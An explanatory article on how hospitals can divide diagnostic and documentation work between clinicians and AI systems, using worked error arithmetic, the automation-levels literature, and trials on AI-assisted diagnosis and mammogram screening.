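# Dividing clinical work between clinicians and AI, and settling their disagreements

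## What are the ways to divide clinical work between a clinician and an AI system?

A clinician (a doctor, nurse or other professional who treats patients) asks about symptoms, examines the patient, orders and interprets tests, decides what is wrong and what to do about it, and records it all. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do parts of this work. Some classify medical images such as X-rays or photographs of the eye, and others turn a recording of a consultation into a draft note. A hospital that uses such a system must decide whether the clinician, the system or both should do each task. If both assess the same patient, the hospital must also decide what to do when their conclusions differ.

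### Three assignments

"Clinician alone" means the clinician uses no AI output. A family doctor works this way when she listens to a patient's chest and diagnoses a cold, or when she types her own note afterwards.

AI alone means that no clinician reviews the case before someone acts on the result. The usual example in diagnosis is screening for diabetic retinopathy, diabetic damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A camera photographs the eye, software reports whether the disease is present, and the patient gets either a referral or a date for the next check without an eye doctor reviewing the photograph. In documentation, an example would be software that reads a finished note, assigns the billing codes and submits the claim without anyone checking the codes.

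In shared work, the clinician and the AI system contribute to the same decision. For example, a radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images) may read a chest X-ray on which software has outlined a suspicious spot. In documentation, a program called an ambient scribe records the conversation in the consulting room and drafts the note. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it, which makes the note formally hers.

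The line between shared work and AI alone is less clear than these definitions suggest. If a doctor signs thirty drafts a day without reading them, the software is in practice working alone, even though the work is officially shared. *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a survey of clinical AI by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), argues that the phrase "human in the loop" describes a position in a workflow and does not guarantee real oversight. Oversight depends on whether the clinician has the time, information and authority to question the software's output.

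Official classifications also have difficulty separating shared work from work done by AI alone. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes that American doctors use for billing, sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. AMA's *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI* says that assistive software detects relevant data and leaves the interpretation to the physician, augmentative software analyses or quantifies the data, and autonomous software draws conclusions. AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, which predates the May 2026 revision of AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, divides the autonomous class into levels. Level I software offers a diagnosis or a plan, and a physician must act to carry it out. Level II software starts the plan, but alerts the physician and gives them a chance to stop it. At Level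 III, the physician gets no such prompt and must take the initiative to object. By the definition used here, Level I is still shared work, because a physician must act before the output affects the patient. Level II is shared only if someone reads the alert in time, and only Level III is plainly AI alone.

### Dividing by task, by case or by stage

Hospitals usually divide diagnosis into parts. One way is by task, where the doctor takes the history and examines the patient, and software reads the image or drafts the note.

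Work can also be divided by case, with the AI and the clinician doing the same task for different patients. For example, software might report the plainly normal chest X-rays while a radiologist reads the rest. This requires a rule for deciding whether the AI, the clinician or both will handle each case. The rule often relies on the software's own measure of certainty. The system gives an answer when its certainty is above a threshold and otherwise hands the case to a clinician, which is known as deferral. Choosing the threshold is a hard problem in itself.

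A hospital can also split the work by stage, so that the clinician and the AI system deal with the same patient one after the other. The hospital then has to choose which goes first, and the order matters because the second may already have the first one's conclusion.

The best-known recent proposal mixes all of these. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, published it as an editorial in the journal *Radiology* in July 2025. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), the press release of the radiological society that owns the journal, describes three models:

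- AI first. Software does the opening part of the work, for instance by gathering the patient's background from the electronic health record, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- Doctor first. The radiologist begins the diagnosis, and software does complementary jobs such as generating the report and recommending follow-up.
- Case allocation. A triage step sorts cases by complexity and clarity. Some go entirely to the AI, some to a radiologist, and the rest to both.

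Rajpurkar and Topol expect a hospital to switch between these ways of dividing the work. A trauma centre might use an AI-first approach for chest X-rays overnight and a doctor-first approach when teaching residents.

The separation is cleaner in some of these examples than in others. If software collects the history and a radiologist reads the scan, they answer different questions and have little to disagree about. With the overnight X-rays, the software reviews the same images that a radiologist interprets later, so the two can disagree. Case allocation also leaves some scans that both assess. Even in its simplest form, where software clears the normal scans and passes on only the abnormal ones, the radiologist knows that the software has flagged every scan on her list as abnormal. These divisions of work reduce the number of disagreements, but a hospital that adopts one still needs a way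 to settle those that remain.

### Why separate the roles at all?

The most obvious arrangement is constant assistance, in which the radiologist and the software read every image together in the hope that the pair will do better than either would alone. Rajpurkar and Topol think this has disappointed, partly because the evidence on combined performance is mixed and partly because of how assistance affects the reader. Radiologists sometimes accept the software's output when it is wrong (automation bias) and sometimes reject it when it is right (which Rajpurkar calls automation neglect, though it is better known as algorithm aversion). A radiologist prone to both errors cannot reliably tell which one is at work on a given scan. As Rajpurkar told RSNA, "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." If the radiologist and the software each handle their own part of the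 workflow, nobody has to make that judgement hundreds of times a day. Rajpurkar and Topol also cite unclear workflows, worries about liability and payment models that give hospitals little reason to adopt AI, though a new division of labour would by itself solve only the first of these.

Whoever writes the sorting rule decides once, for thousands of patients, when to trust the AI, a judgement the radiologist would otherwise make scan by scan. This may well be an improvement, since a hospital can test a rule before using it and can't easily test how a radiologist's mood affects their decisions, but a mistake in the rule affects every patient it covers.

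Other specialists draw a different lesson from the same difficulty. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist interviewed alongside Rajpurkar in *Getting Along With AI* (Orenstein, 2025), holds that the combination beats either one alone. He thinks the contrary results suggest that clinicians need training in how to use AI. Nina Kottler of the practice group Radiology Partners told Orenstein that her group had evaluated several models on thousands of examinations. The software found disease that physicians missed, and expert physicians found disease that the software missed. This is called complementarity: clinician and AI make different errors, so a combination can beat the better of the two. To get that improvement, somebody still has to pick the right answer each time the two differ.

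The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Langlotz accepts that in some screening settings AI may work best without human oversight when the images are almost certainly normal, which amounts to case allocation. Rajpurkar told Orenstein that the evidence on biases comes from fairly narrow tools, and that systems able to detect many conditions at once "might completely change this equation". He has a stake in the answer because, as Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* notes, he co-founded a2z Radiology AI, which develops such systems. The editorial is best read as a proposal, since it calls for pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes.

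### Fitts's list and the levels of automation

Long before medical AI, people wanted to give humans and machines the jobs that suited each. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that contained eleven statements about what humans and machines each do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints them. According to the list, humans were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering relevant facts over long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines of the time were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once.

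Read literally, the list would have assigned every X-ray to a human, because reading an X-ray is pattern perception. Software now does a good deal of that reading. Fitts and his co-authors had acknowledged that nobody could foresee what machines people would build, and by 1962 Fitts was calling his own list "trivial and somewhat misleading". Most of its entries are now out of date, but the case for role separation still relies on its method of comparing humans with machines and giving each task to the better one.

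A list of this kind assigns each task entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead describes four functions that a system can each automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software that outlines a lump on a scan automates analysis. If it also recommends a biopsy, it is helping to choose an action, and if it books the appointment, it is carrying one out.

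They gave ten levels of automation for choosing an action, which Gawron (2019) reproduces in *Automation in Aviation*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one alternative, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, at level 7 it acts first and informs the human afterwards, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the human. For a hospital, the big step is from level 5 to level 6, where the computer no longer needs the clinician's approval and acts unless the clinician stops it. However, Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex plants, agree with a fellow researcher that these models may not describe how operators actually behave.

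A deeper objection to both the list and the scale is that dividing the work also changes the part left to the person. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about chemical plants and flight decks. Automation takes away the easy parts of the job and makes the hard parts harder. An operator who only watches loses the skill that comes from doing the work, yet has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Even a motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The operator must also check that the machine is doing the job properly, although the owners installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

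Much of this carries over to radiology. If software clears every plainly normal scan, the radiologist is left with the difficult ones, and a trainee sees few normal scans to compare with abnormal ones. Bainbridge's worry that operators need time to work out what a plant is doing while it keeps running applies less well, because an X-ray stays still and a radiologist can look at it afresh. Automating documentation also changes the clinician's work, though less severely. As DiMe notes, an ambient scribe cuts the time spent writing but adds the task of checking and correcting what the software wrote, which takes a different skill and is probably duller.

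Dekker and Woods went further in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002) and rejected "who does what" as the question. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that because automation transforms how people work, designers should instead ask how to make people and machines get along. De Winter and Dodou reasonably reply that theories of cooperation don't determine whether to automate a given function. A hospital with a backlog of unread scans has to decide whether to automate the reading before it can deal with the changes to people's work that Dekker and Woods describe.

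### The vocabulary of disagreement

Most of the terms come from breast screening, because in many screening programmes two people read every image. Suppose that 1,000 women attend and 10 of them have cancer. A reader flags 8 of the 10, so her sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom she flags, is 80%. She clears 891 of the 990 women without cancer, so her specificity, the share of people without the disease whom she clears, is 90%. The other 99 are false alarms. If one of the 2 cancers she missed is found before the next screen is due, it is called an interval cancer.

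The reader has flagged 107 women, and only 8 of them, about 7%, have cancer. If the same reader saw 1,000 emergency patients, 300 of whom had the condition, she would flag 240 sick people and 70 healthy ones, so 77% of her flags would be right. Kottler told Orenstein that where a disease is rare, a physician needs to check an AI system's positive findings, while its all-clears are more dependable. That is true, but it makes the software look slightly better than it is. In the screening example, 891 of the 893 all-clears are correct, but a machine that cleared everybody would be right 990 times in 1,000.

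In double reading, a second reader judges the same 1,000 images. Suppose the second reader flags 90 women, 70 of whom the first reader also flagged. The first reader alone flagged 37 women and the second alone flagged 20, so they disagree on 57. In arbitration, a third reader or a panel settles these disagreements. If the arbiter upholds 17 of the 57 flags, the programme calls back 87 women for further tests, a recall rate of 8.7%. The same calculation applies if an AI system replaces either reader.

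Outside screening there is often no third reader. The clinician sees the AI's recommendation and either follows it or overrides it, for example by looking at an X-ray and sending the patient home when the software has flagged a fracture. Suppose the software is wrong on 20 of 200 X-rays, and a radiologist who would have read all 200 correctly by herself follows it on 12 of those 20, which is automation bias. If she also rejects 30 of the 180 right answers, that is algorithm aversion. The hospital's log will contain 38 overrides, 8 that corrected the software and 30 that introduced a mistake, but nobody can tell which are which without finding out what the patients had.

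## Does a clinician working with an AI do better than either alone?

The "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, the study of computing in health care, is an assumption that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (*BMJ Digital Health & AI*, 2026) points out that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems. In those studies, the doctors must sometimes have rejected a right answer or never asked for it.

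### The arithmetic of complementarity

Suppose a clinician and an AI separately judge the same 1,000 cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The clinician gets 150 wrong and the AI gets 100 wrong, including 60 cases that both get wrong. That leaves 90 cases where only the clinician is wrong and 40 where only the AI is.

With just two possible answers, the clinician and the AI agree on the 60 cases that both get wrong, so comparing their answers will never reveal those errors. They disagree on the other 130. If whoever settles the disagreements picks the right answer in a share p of them, the pair makes

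errors = 60 + 130(1 − p).

Settling every disagreement correctly would still leave 60 errors. To make fewer errors than the AI's 100, the clinician has to settle more than 90 of the 130 disagreements correctly, or about 69%. To improve on the clinician's own 150, more than 40 is enough, or about 31%. Settling every disagreement by coin toss would leave 125 errors on average, which is better than the clinician alone and worse than the AI alone. A study that compares only assisted clinicians with unassisted ones therefore can't show whether the clinician adds anything to the AI.

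The 69% is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, so anyone who always sides with the AI achieves it. The threshold is easier to understand in terms of overrides. Each correct override removes one of the AI's 100 errors and each mistaken override adds one, so the pair beats the AI if more than half of the overrides are right. If the clinician overrides the AI 20 times and is right 15 times, the pair makes 90 errors. A radiologist whose 38 overrides include only 8 corrections would make fewer errors by accepting the AI's answers.

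Most clinicians start from their own opinion, though, which makes the task harder. Our clinician starts with 150 errors. To match the AI, she has to give up 50 more wrong answers than right ones, for instance 60 wrong and 10 right.

The amount of overlap matters too. Here the clinician still makes 150 errors and the AI 100, and only the number they share changes:

| Cases both get wrong | Disagreements | Share to settle correctly to beat the AI | Fewest errors possible |
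|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 220 | more than 61% | 15 |
| 60 | 130 | more than 69% | 60 |
| 90 | 70 | more than 86% | 90 |
| 100 | 50 | impossible | 100 |

The first row shows what we would expect if the clinician's and the AI's errors were independent. Real errors probably overlap more, since a blurred image or a very small tumour is hard for both. In the last row, the clinician is wrong whenever the AI is, so she cannot correct any of the AI's errors, even though they still disagree on 50 cases.

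The calculation treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which no hospital would do. It also assumes that the clinician forms the same first opinion whether or not the AI is there, though some of the evidence below suggests otherwise.

### What the experiments found

The most cited evidence covers many fields besides medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of the scores' usual spread. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two, people alone or AI alone, by 0.23. The coin-tosser's 125 errors also fall between the clinician's result and the AI's.

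When people outperformed the AI, combining the two produced better results than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combined systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with an experiment that used one design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. If we assume that the people's errors and the AI's were independent, we can estimate how often the participants settled disagreements correctly. On the hotel reviews, they did so about 60% of the time, but needed 69% to beat the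 AI. On the birds, they did so about 86% of the time, and needed only 61% to beat unaided people. The bird estimates are rougher because there may have been more than two possible answers. So the same sort of people, working with an equally accurate AI, did well or badly depending on how much they knew about the subject.

Vaccaro and colleagues also analyzed decisions and creative work separately. When people chose among fixed options, as in diagnosing a fracture, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people produced something open-ended, the estimated gain of 0.19 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Writing a consultation note is closer to the second kind of task. The researchers suggest that the results differ because writing mixes parts that need human knowledge with routine text that a machine can fill in. This fairly describes a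 clinical note, though they did not test notes.

Most of those experiments used older AI, so the same team repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers and find much the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53 but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments never measured the AI by itself. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different sub-tasks. This fits Rajpurkar and Topol's case for separate roles, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage.

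Much of the current argument in medicine began with a trial of GPT-4, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 directly, it scored 92%.

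This result supports only limited conclusions. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the effect of access to GPT-4 could plausibly have been anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that this range rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4's own score came from three runs through six cases, with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. Fourteen of the 50 doctors had used such a chatbot at most once. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in how to write prompts might help, but they did not test this or any other explanation for the result. They also warn that the result does not justify letting the software diagnose by itself, because clinicians had selected and summarised the information in each case.

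Later trials suggest that the gap between assisted doctors and the AI varies a great deal. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) tabulates several of them. In a second trial by Goh's group, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients. They scored 35.7% alone and 43.0% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. In a Google study of 302 difficult published cases, 20 doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top ten 44.4% of the time alone and 51.7% with the AI, while the AI alone did so 59.1% of the time. AI assistance closed about nine-tenths of the gap between unassisted doctors and the AI in Goh's second trial and about half in Google's, compared with about a ninth in Goh's first. Assisted doctors didn't beat the AI in any of the three trials, but these gains suggest that doctors can use good advice.

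### A newer model in the emergency department

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) is the strongest recent comparison on real patients. The researchers tested o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, on 76 emergency department patients at a Boston hospital. For each patient, o1 and two experienced physicians separately produced a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that might explain the symptoms) from the text in the record at three stages. Two other physicians scored the lists and could rarely tell which were the AI's. The table gives the percentage of lists that contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

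| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead is largest on arrival, when little is known about the patient. By admission, its lead over the better physician has shrunk to two patients.

The same paper includes five experiments on written cases, some with far larger gaps. On five management cases, o1-preview, an early version of the model, had a median score of 89%, against 34% for doctors with ordinary references. A letter to *Science*, reprinted by allenlimd in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that the scoring was partly responsible. Most questions gave points for each correct item and took none away for unnecessary tests, so a long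 answer had an advantage over a focused one. The diagnostic scores had a similar weakness. On 101 published cases, o1-preview put the right diagnosis first 66.3% of the time and somewhere in its top ten 81.2% of the time. The letter also objects that these experiments compared the model with doctors graded by other researchers in earlier studies. According to the letter, the emergency experiment is the best part of the paper. I think that is right, because the physicians and the model had the same patients and graders in that experiment.

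Brodeur's team had become more cautious by then. In the study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) claimed superhuman performance in every experiment. The published version dropped the word "superhuman". It also lists limits that matter for dividing up work. The model and the physicians saw only text, and emergency doctors are often less concerned with naming the disease than with deciding who needs treatment now and who can go home.

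The main gap for judging pairs, though, is that no physician worked with o1. At triage, o1's lists covered 51 of the 76 patients and the better physician's covered 42. Pooling their lists would have covered anywhere from 51 patients, if o1 was right about everyone the physician got right, to all 76, if the physician was right about everyone o1 missed. We can't tell from their separate scores where in that range the pair would have landed, and newer models have since replaced o1.

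### What wrong advice does

Clinicians who work with an AI will sometimes receive bad advice, and in several experiments researchers have deliberately given it to them. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes two of these experiments. In one, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians in 13 American states to assess patients with acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than without AI. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

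In a 2026 trial in *NEJM AI*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Lahore tested whether AI errors mislead physicians even after training. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to judge the software's answers. Each diagnosed six written cases, with ChatGPT available if they wanted it. Half of the physicians had access to sound suggestions for every case, while for the other half the researchers had planted errors in three. One of these three cases described a woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day and antibodies that pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerve-muscle connection. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received.

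The physicians with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, it amounts to about 23 points per case. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants did so. Bihorac points out that the trial can't show how much the training helped, because everyone took the course. The trial does show that physicians were still vulnerable to flawed advice after 20 hours of training.

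These trials measure how much harm wrong advice does, but not whether an AI does more harm than good overall, which also depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose an AI is wrong in one case in ten and its wrong advice lowers clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points in those cases. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of about 1.1 points, which the good advice would offset if it added 1.3 points in the other nine-tenths. In Qazi's trial the advice was wrong half the time, and no hospital should keep a system that is wrong that often. The more realistic danger is an AI that is usually right but wrong about one kind of patient, because its good record elsewhere gives the clinician little reason to doubt it.

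Radiologists can do worse with AI than without it when the AI misses a cancer. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study by Adnan Taib and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, that tracked radiologists' eyes as they read a test set of 60 mammograms with or without AI. The AI missed a cancer in 14 cases. Radiologists detected 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it. With it, they also made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot), 0.44 a second against 0.47, so they seem to have searched less thoroughly when the AI had marked nothing.

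In another 14 cases the AI flagged something harmless, and radiologists correctly cleared 39% of these women with the AI and 21% without it. These cases were hard even without the AI, and unaided radiologists made the same mistake as the AI 79% of the time. Most unaided radiologists caught the cancers that the AI missed, so a second reader had the most to contribute in those cases, but they were also the cases where using the AI reduced radiologists' accuracy most.

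The result also undermines the assumption that the clinician's first opinion stays the same. In the 1,000-case example, the number of shared errors was already set at 60 before anyone compared answers. But if a radiologist searches less because the software found nothing, she may never form the opinion that would have contradicted it. The case then moves from the 130 disagreements, where somebody might correct it, to the shared errors, which nobody will notice. Of the cancers the AI missed, the share that radiologists also missed rose from 29% to 61%. One possible remedy is to have the radiologist record her opinion before she sees the AI's, though this has its own difficulties.

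The study was small and used one company's software, and the radiologists had little experience reading with AI. The test set also contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see. But in an accompanying editorial, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser worried that experience might make things worse, because radiologists used to an AI that performs well might overlook a change after an update to the software or the mammography machine. She recommended that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of its own cases.

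### Would the AI do better without the doctor?

If doctors reject good advice from AI and follow bad advice, perhaps AI should provide care without them. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA* in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued for something close to this. They think the physician Robert Wachter had the order wrong when he wrote that doctors aided by AI would provide the best care and that AI by itself would be medicine's "economy class".

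*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) starts from the claim that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. It gives three main examples. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors managed 15.9% on 302 of them. Across 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, favourably for history-taking 85% of the time and human doctors 50%. A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis in 56 hard cases about four times as often as doctors, at lower cost, though the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

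They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who checks its work will probably make the results worse. Their evidence is the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, GPT-4's 92% against the assisted doctors' 76%, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI beat neither the AI alone nor the better of the two. One cause they cite is algorithm aversion, which appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. They also expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving while doctors who rely on it may lose their skills. They compare this to chess, where teams of humans and computers once beat computers alone but no longer did by 2017. They predict that by 2030 autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" of medicine's cognitive workflows.

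epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that the authors make an exception for radiology, where they accept that doctors and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. This is consistent with their rule, which applies only where the AI is clearly better, but it also shows how much depends on the comparison between AI and doctor in each task. Radiology has a long record of AI use, and breast screening has large trials in real patients, which mostly concern how to sort cases. The authors are more confident about taking histories and managing disease, where the tests are further from practice.

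The arithmetic doesn't support their claim as a general rule. In the 1,000-case example, the AI is better than the clinician, and a clinician who overrides it only when she is nearly certain will still improve on it. In the experiments, people with the final say usually failed to do this. That is a good reason to distrust the usual arrangement, in which the doctor receives the AI's advice and then decides for herself. It is weaker evidence against an arrangement in which the AI's answer stands unless the doctor can give a specific reason against it, and few experiments have tested that.

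The evidence for the five tasks also has problems. Nearly all of it comes from written cases or actors playing patients, as Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge. Actual patients leave things out and come back with new symptoms, and somebody has to notice that they look ill. DiMe found that strong results for medical AI do not consistently carry over to real clinical settings. Emanuel and his co-authors also dismiss an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear AI advantage, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is fair, but epocrates points out that newer models have also replaced the ones in the studies they cite in their favour. Those studies include the GPT-4 trial, their most striking example of a doctor holding the AI back.

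The objection I find most persuasive is that doctors can do better on a measurable step without their patients doing any better. Ranji makes this point in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, drawing on decades of attempts to improve the quality of care. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The AI was assisting clinicians, so the result weakens easy claims for assisted care as much as those for AI alone. Emanuel's side also has some evidence from patients. In a 2023 trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 under standard care. But adjusting one drug to meet a measured target is a much narrower job than finding out why someone is breathless.

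Two of the four authors also stand to gain if they are right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to look carefully at which studies they left out, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The American Medical Association (AMA) takes the opposite position and has an interest of its own, since it represents doctors. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that AI should assist. In the same week as the *JAMA* article, it released a framework written with DiMe. According to the AMA's *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine*, the framework identifies five enduring responsibilities of physicians, including preserving trust through human connection and exercising clinical judgement. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role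 in the age of AI* that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in the emergency room.

Most people would probably answer no, but this doesn't address Emanuel's argument about who gets the diagnosis right. The two sides are partly talking about different jobs. A hospital could accept everything the AMA says about trust and still let software choose the tests, and an AI that chose better tests wouldn't necessarily be able to examine a frightened patient or persuade him to stay overnight.

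### Four zones

The arithmetic suggests that the answer will differ from task to task, though both sides tend to argue about doctors and AI in general. A framework proposed in 2026 to account for these differences sorts tasks by the relative accuracy of the clinician and the AI and by how much their errors overlap. It has four zones: human-dominant, AI-dominant, hybrid review and disagreement resolution.

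These are two of the quantities in the calculation, so we can test the map with numbers. Each row below again assumes 1,000 yes-or-no cases.

| Situation | Clinician's errors | AI's errors | Shared errors | Disagreements | Share to settle correctly to beat the better one | Fewest errors possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI far better, high overlap | 200 | 50 | 45 | 160 | more than 97% | 45 |
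| AI far better, low overlap | 200 | 50 | 10 | 230 | more than 83% | 10 |
| Equally good, high overlap | 100 | 100 | 90 | 20 | more than 50% | 90 |
| Equally good, low overlap | 100 | 100 | 10 | 180 | more than 50% | 10 |

An AI-dominant arrangement makes sense in the first row, because someone would have to examine 160 disagreements to remove at most 5 errors, and would very likely add more than 5. If we swap the clinician and the AI, the same figures describe a human-dominant task. Disagreement resolution suits the fourth row. There the clinician and the AI are wrong about different patients, so anyone who can settle disagreements even slightly better than a coin flip will improve on both.

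The choice is harder in the second row. The AI is as far ahead as in the first, but the clinician is right in 40 of the 50 cases that it gets wrong, so settling every disagreement correctly would cut the errors from 50 to 10. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would miss this and let the AI work alone. Achieving a useful part of that reduction depends on recognising those 40 cases among 230 disagreements. If the clinician's confidence is a good guide to when she is right, the hospital should keep her involved. Otherwise it should follow the AI. Measuring accuracy and overlap will not show whether her confidence is a good guide.

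In the third row, the two readers are equally good and make the same mistakes, so having both review the case would achieve very little, even if it is called "hybrid review". They agree on 980 cases, including 90 that both get wrong. To find those errors, the hospital would need new information, such as a different kind of test or a later check on what happened to the patient. If it only wants the most accurate answer the two can give, it could use whichever is cheaper.

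So the map can help decide where a second opinion could be useful, but it leaves out the third quantity, p, which determines whether it will be. The map also requires the clinician's and the AI's separate answers on the same patients, along with what those patients turned out to have, and few hospitals routinely collect these data. A task can also move between zones. In the Boston emergency department, o1 led the better physician by 12 percentage points when patients arrived and by 3 when they were admitted, so the best division of work may change for the same patient within a few hours.

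## How can cases be sorted between the AI, the clinician and both?

Accuracy and overlap are measured across a whole task, but an AI that is worse than the clinician on average may still be better on some patients, such as those with plainly normal scans. A sorting rule is meant to pick out these patients before anyone reads their images.

### Two thresholds

The simplest sorting rule uses the AI's estimate of the probability, p, that a patient has the disease. If p is below a lower threshold, the AI alone clears the patient. If p is above an upper threshold, the AI alone sends the patient for further tests. A clinician decides about everyone in between.

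Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a rule of this kind on past mammograms from the German screening programme. They used the AI's answer where it was confident, and otherwise the decision a radiologist had recorded at the time. They tested the rule on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two sites whose images were not used to develop the AI.

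The AI was worse than the radiologists overall. It found 84.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of the healthy women, while the average radiologist found 87.2% and cleared 93.4%. Yet combining them worked better than using either alone, because the AI outperformed the radiologists on the exams where it was confident. The results depended on how cautiously the researchers set the clearing threshold. The first column of the table gives the share of cancers that scored above this threshold on the data used to set it. The upper threshold stays the same throughout.

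| Cancers kept above the clearing threshold | Exams correctly cleared by the AI | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| 97% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 98% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 99% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Radiologist alone | none | 87.2% | 93.4% |

When the AI clears fewer exams, the AI and radiologists together find more cancers but also raise more false alarms, because radiologists recall some healthy women whom the AI would have cleared.

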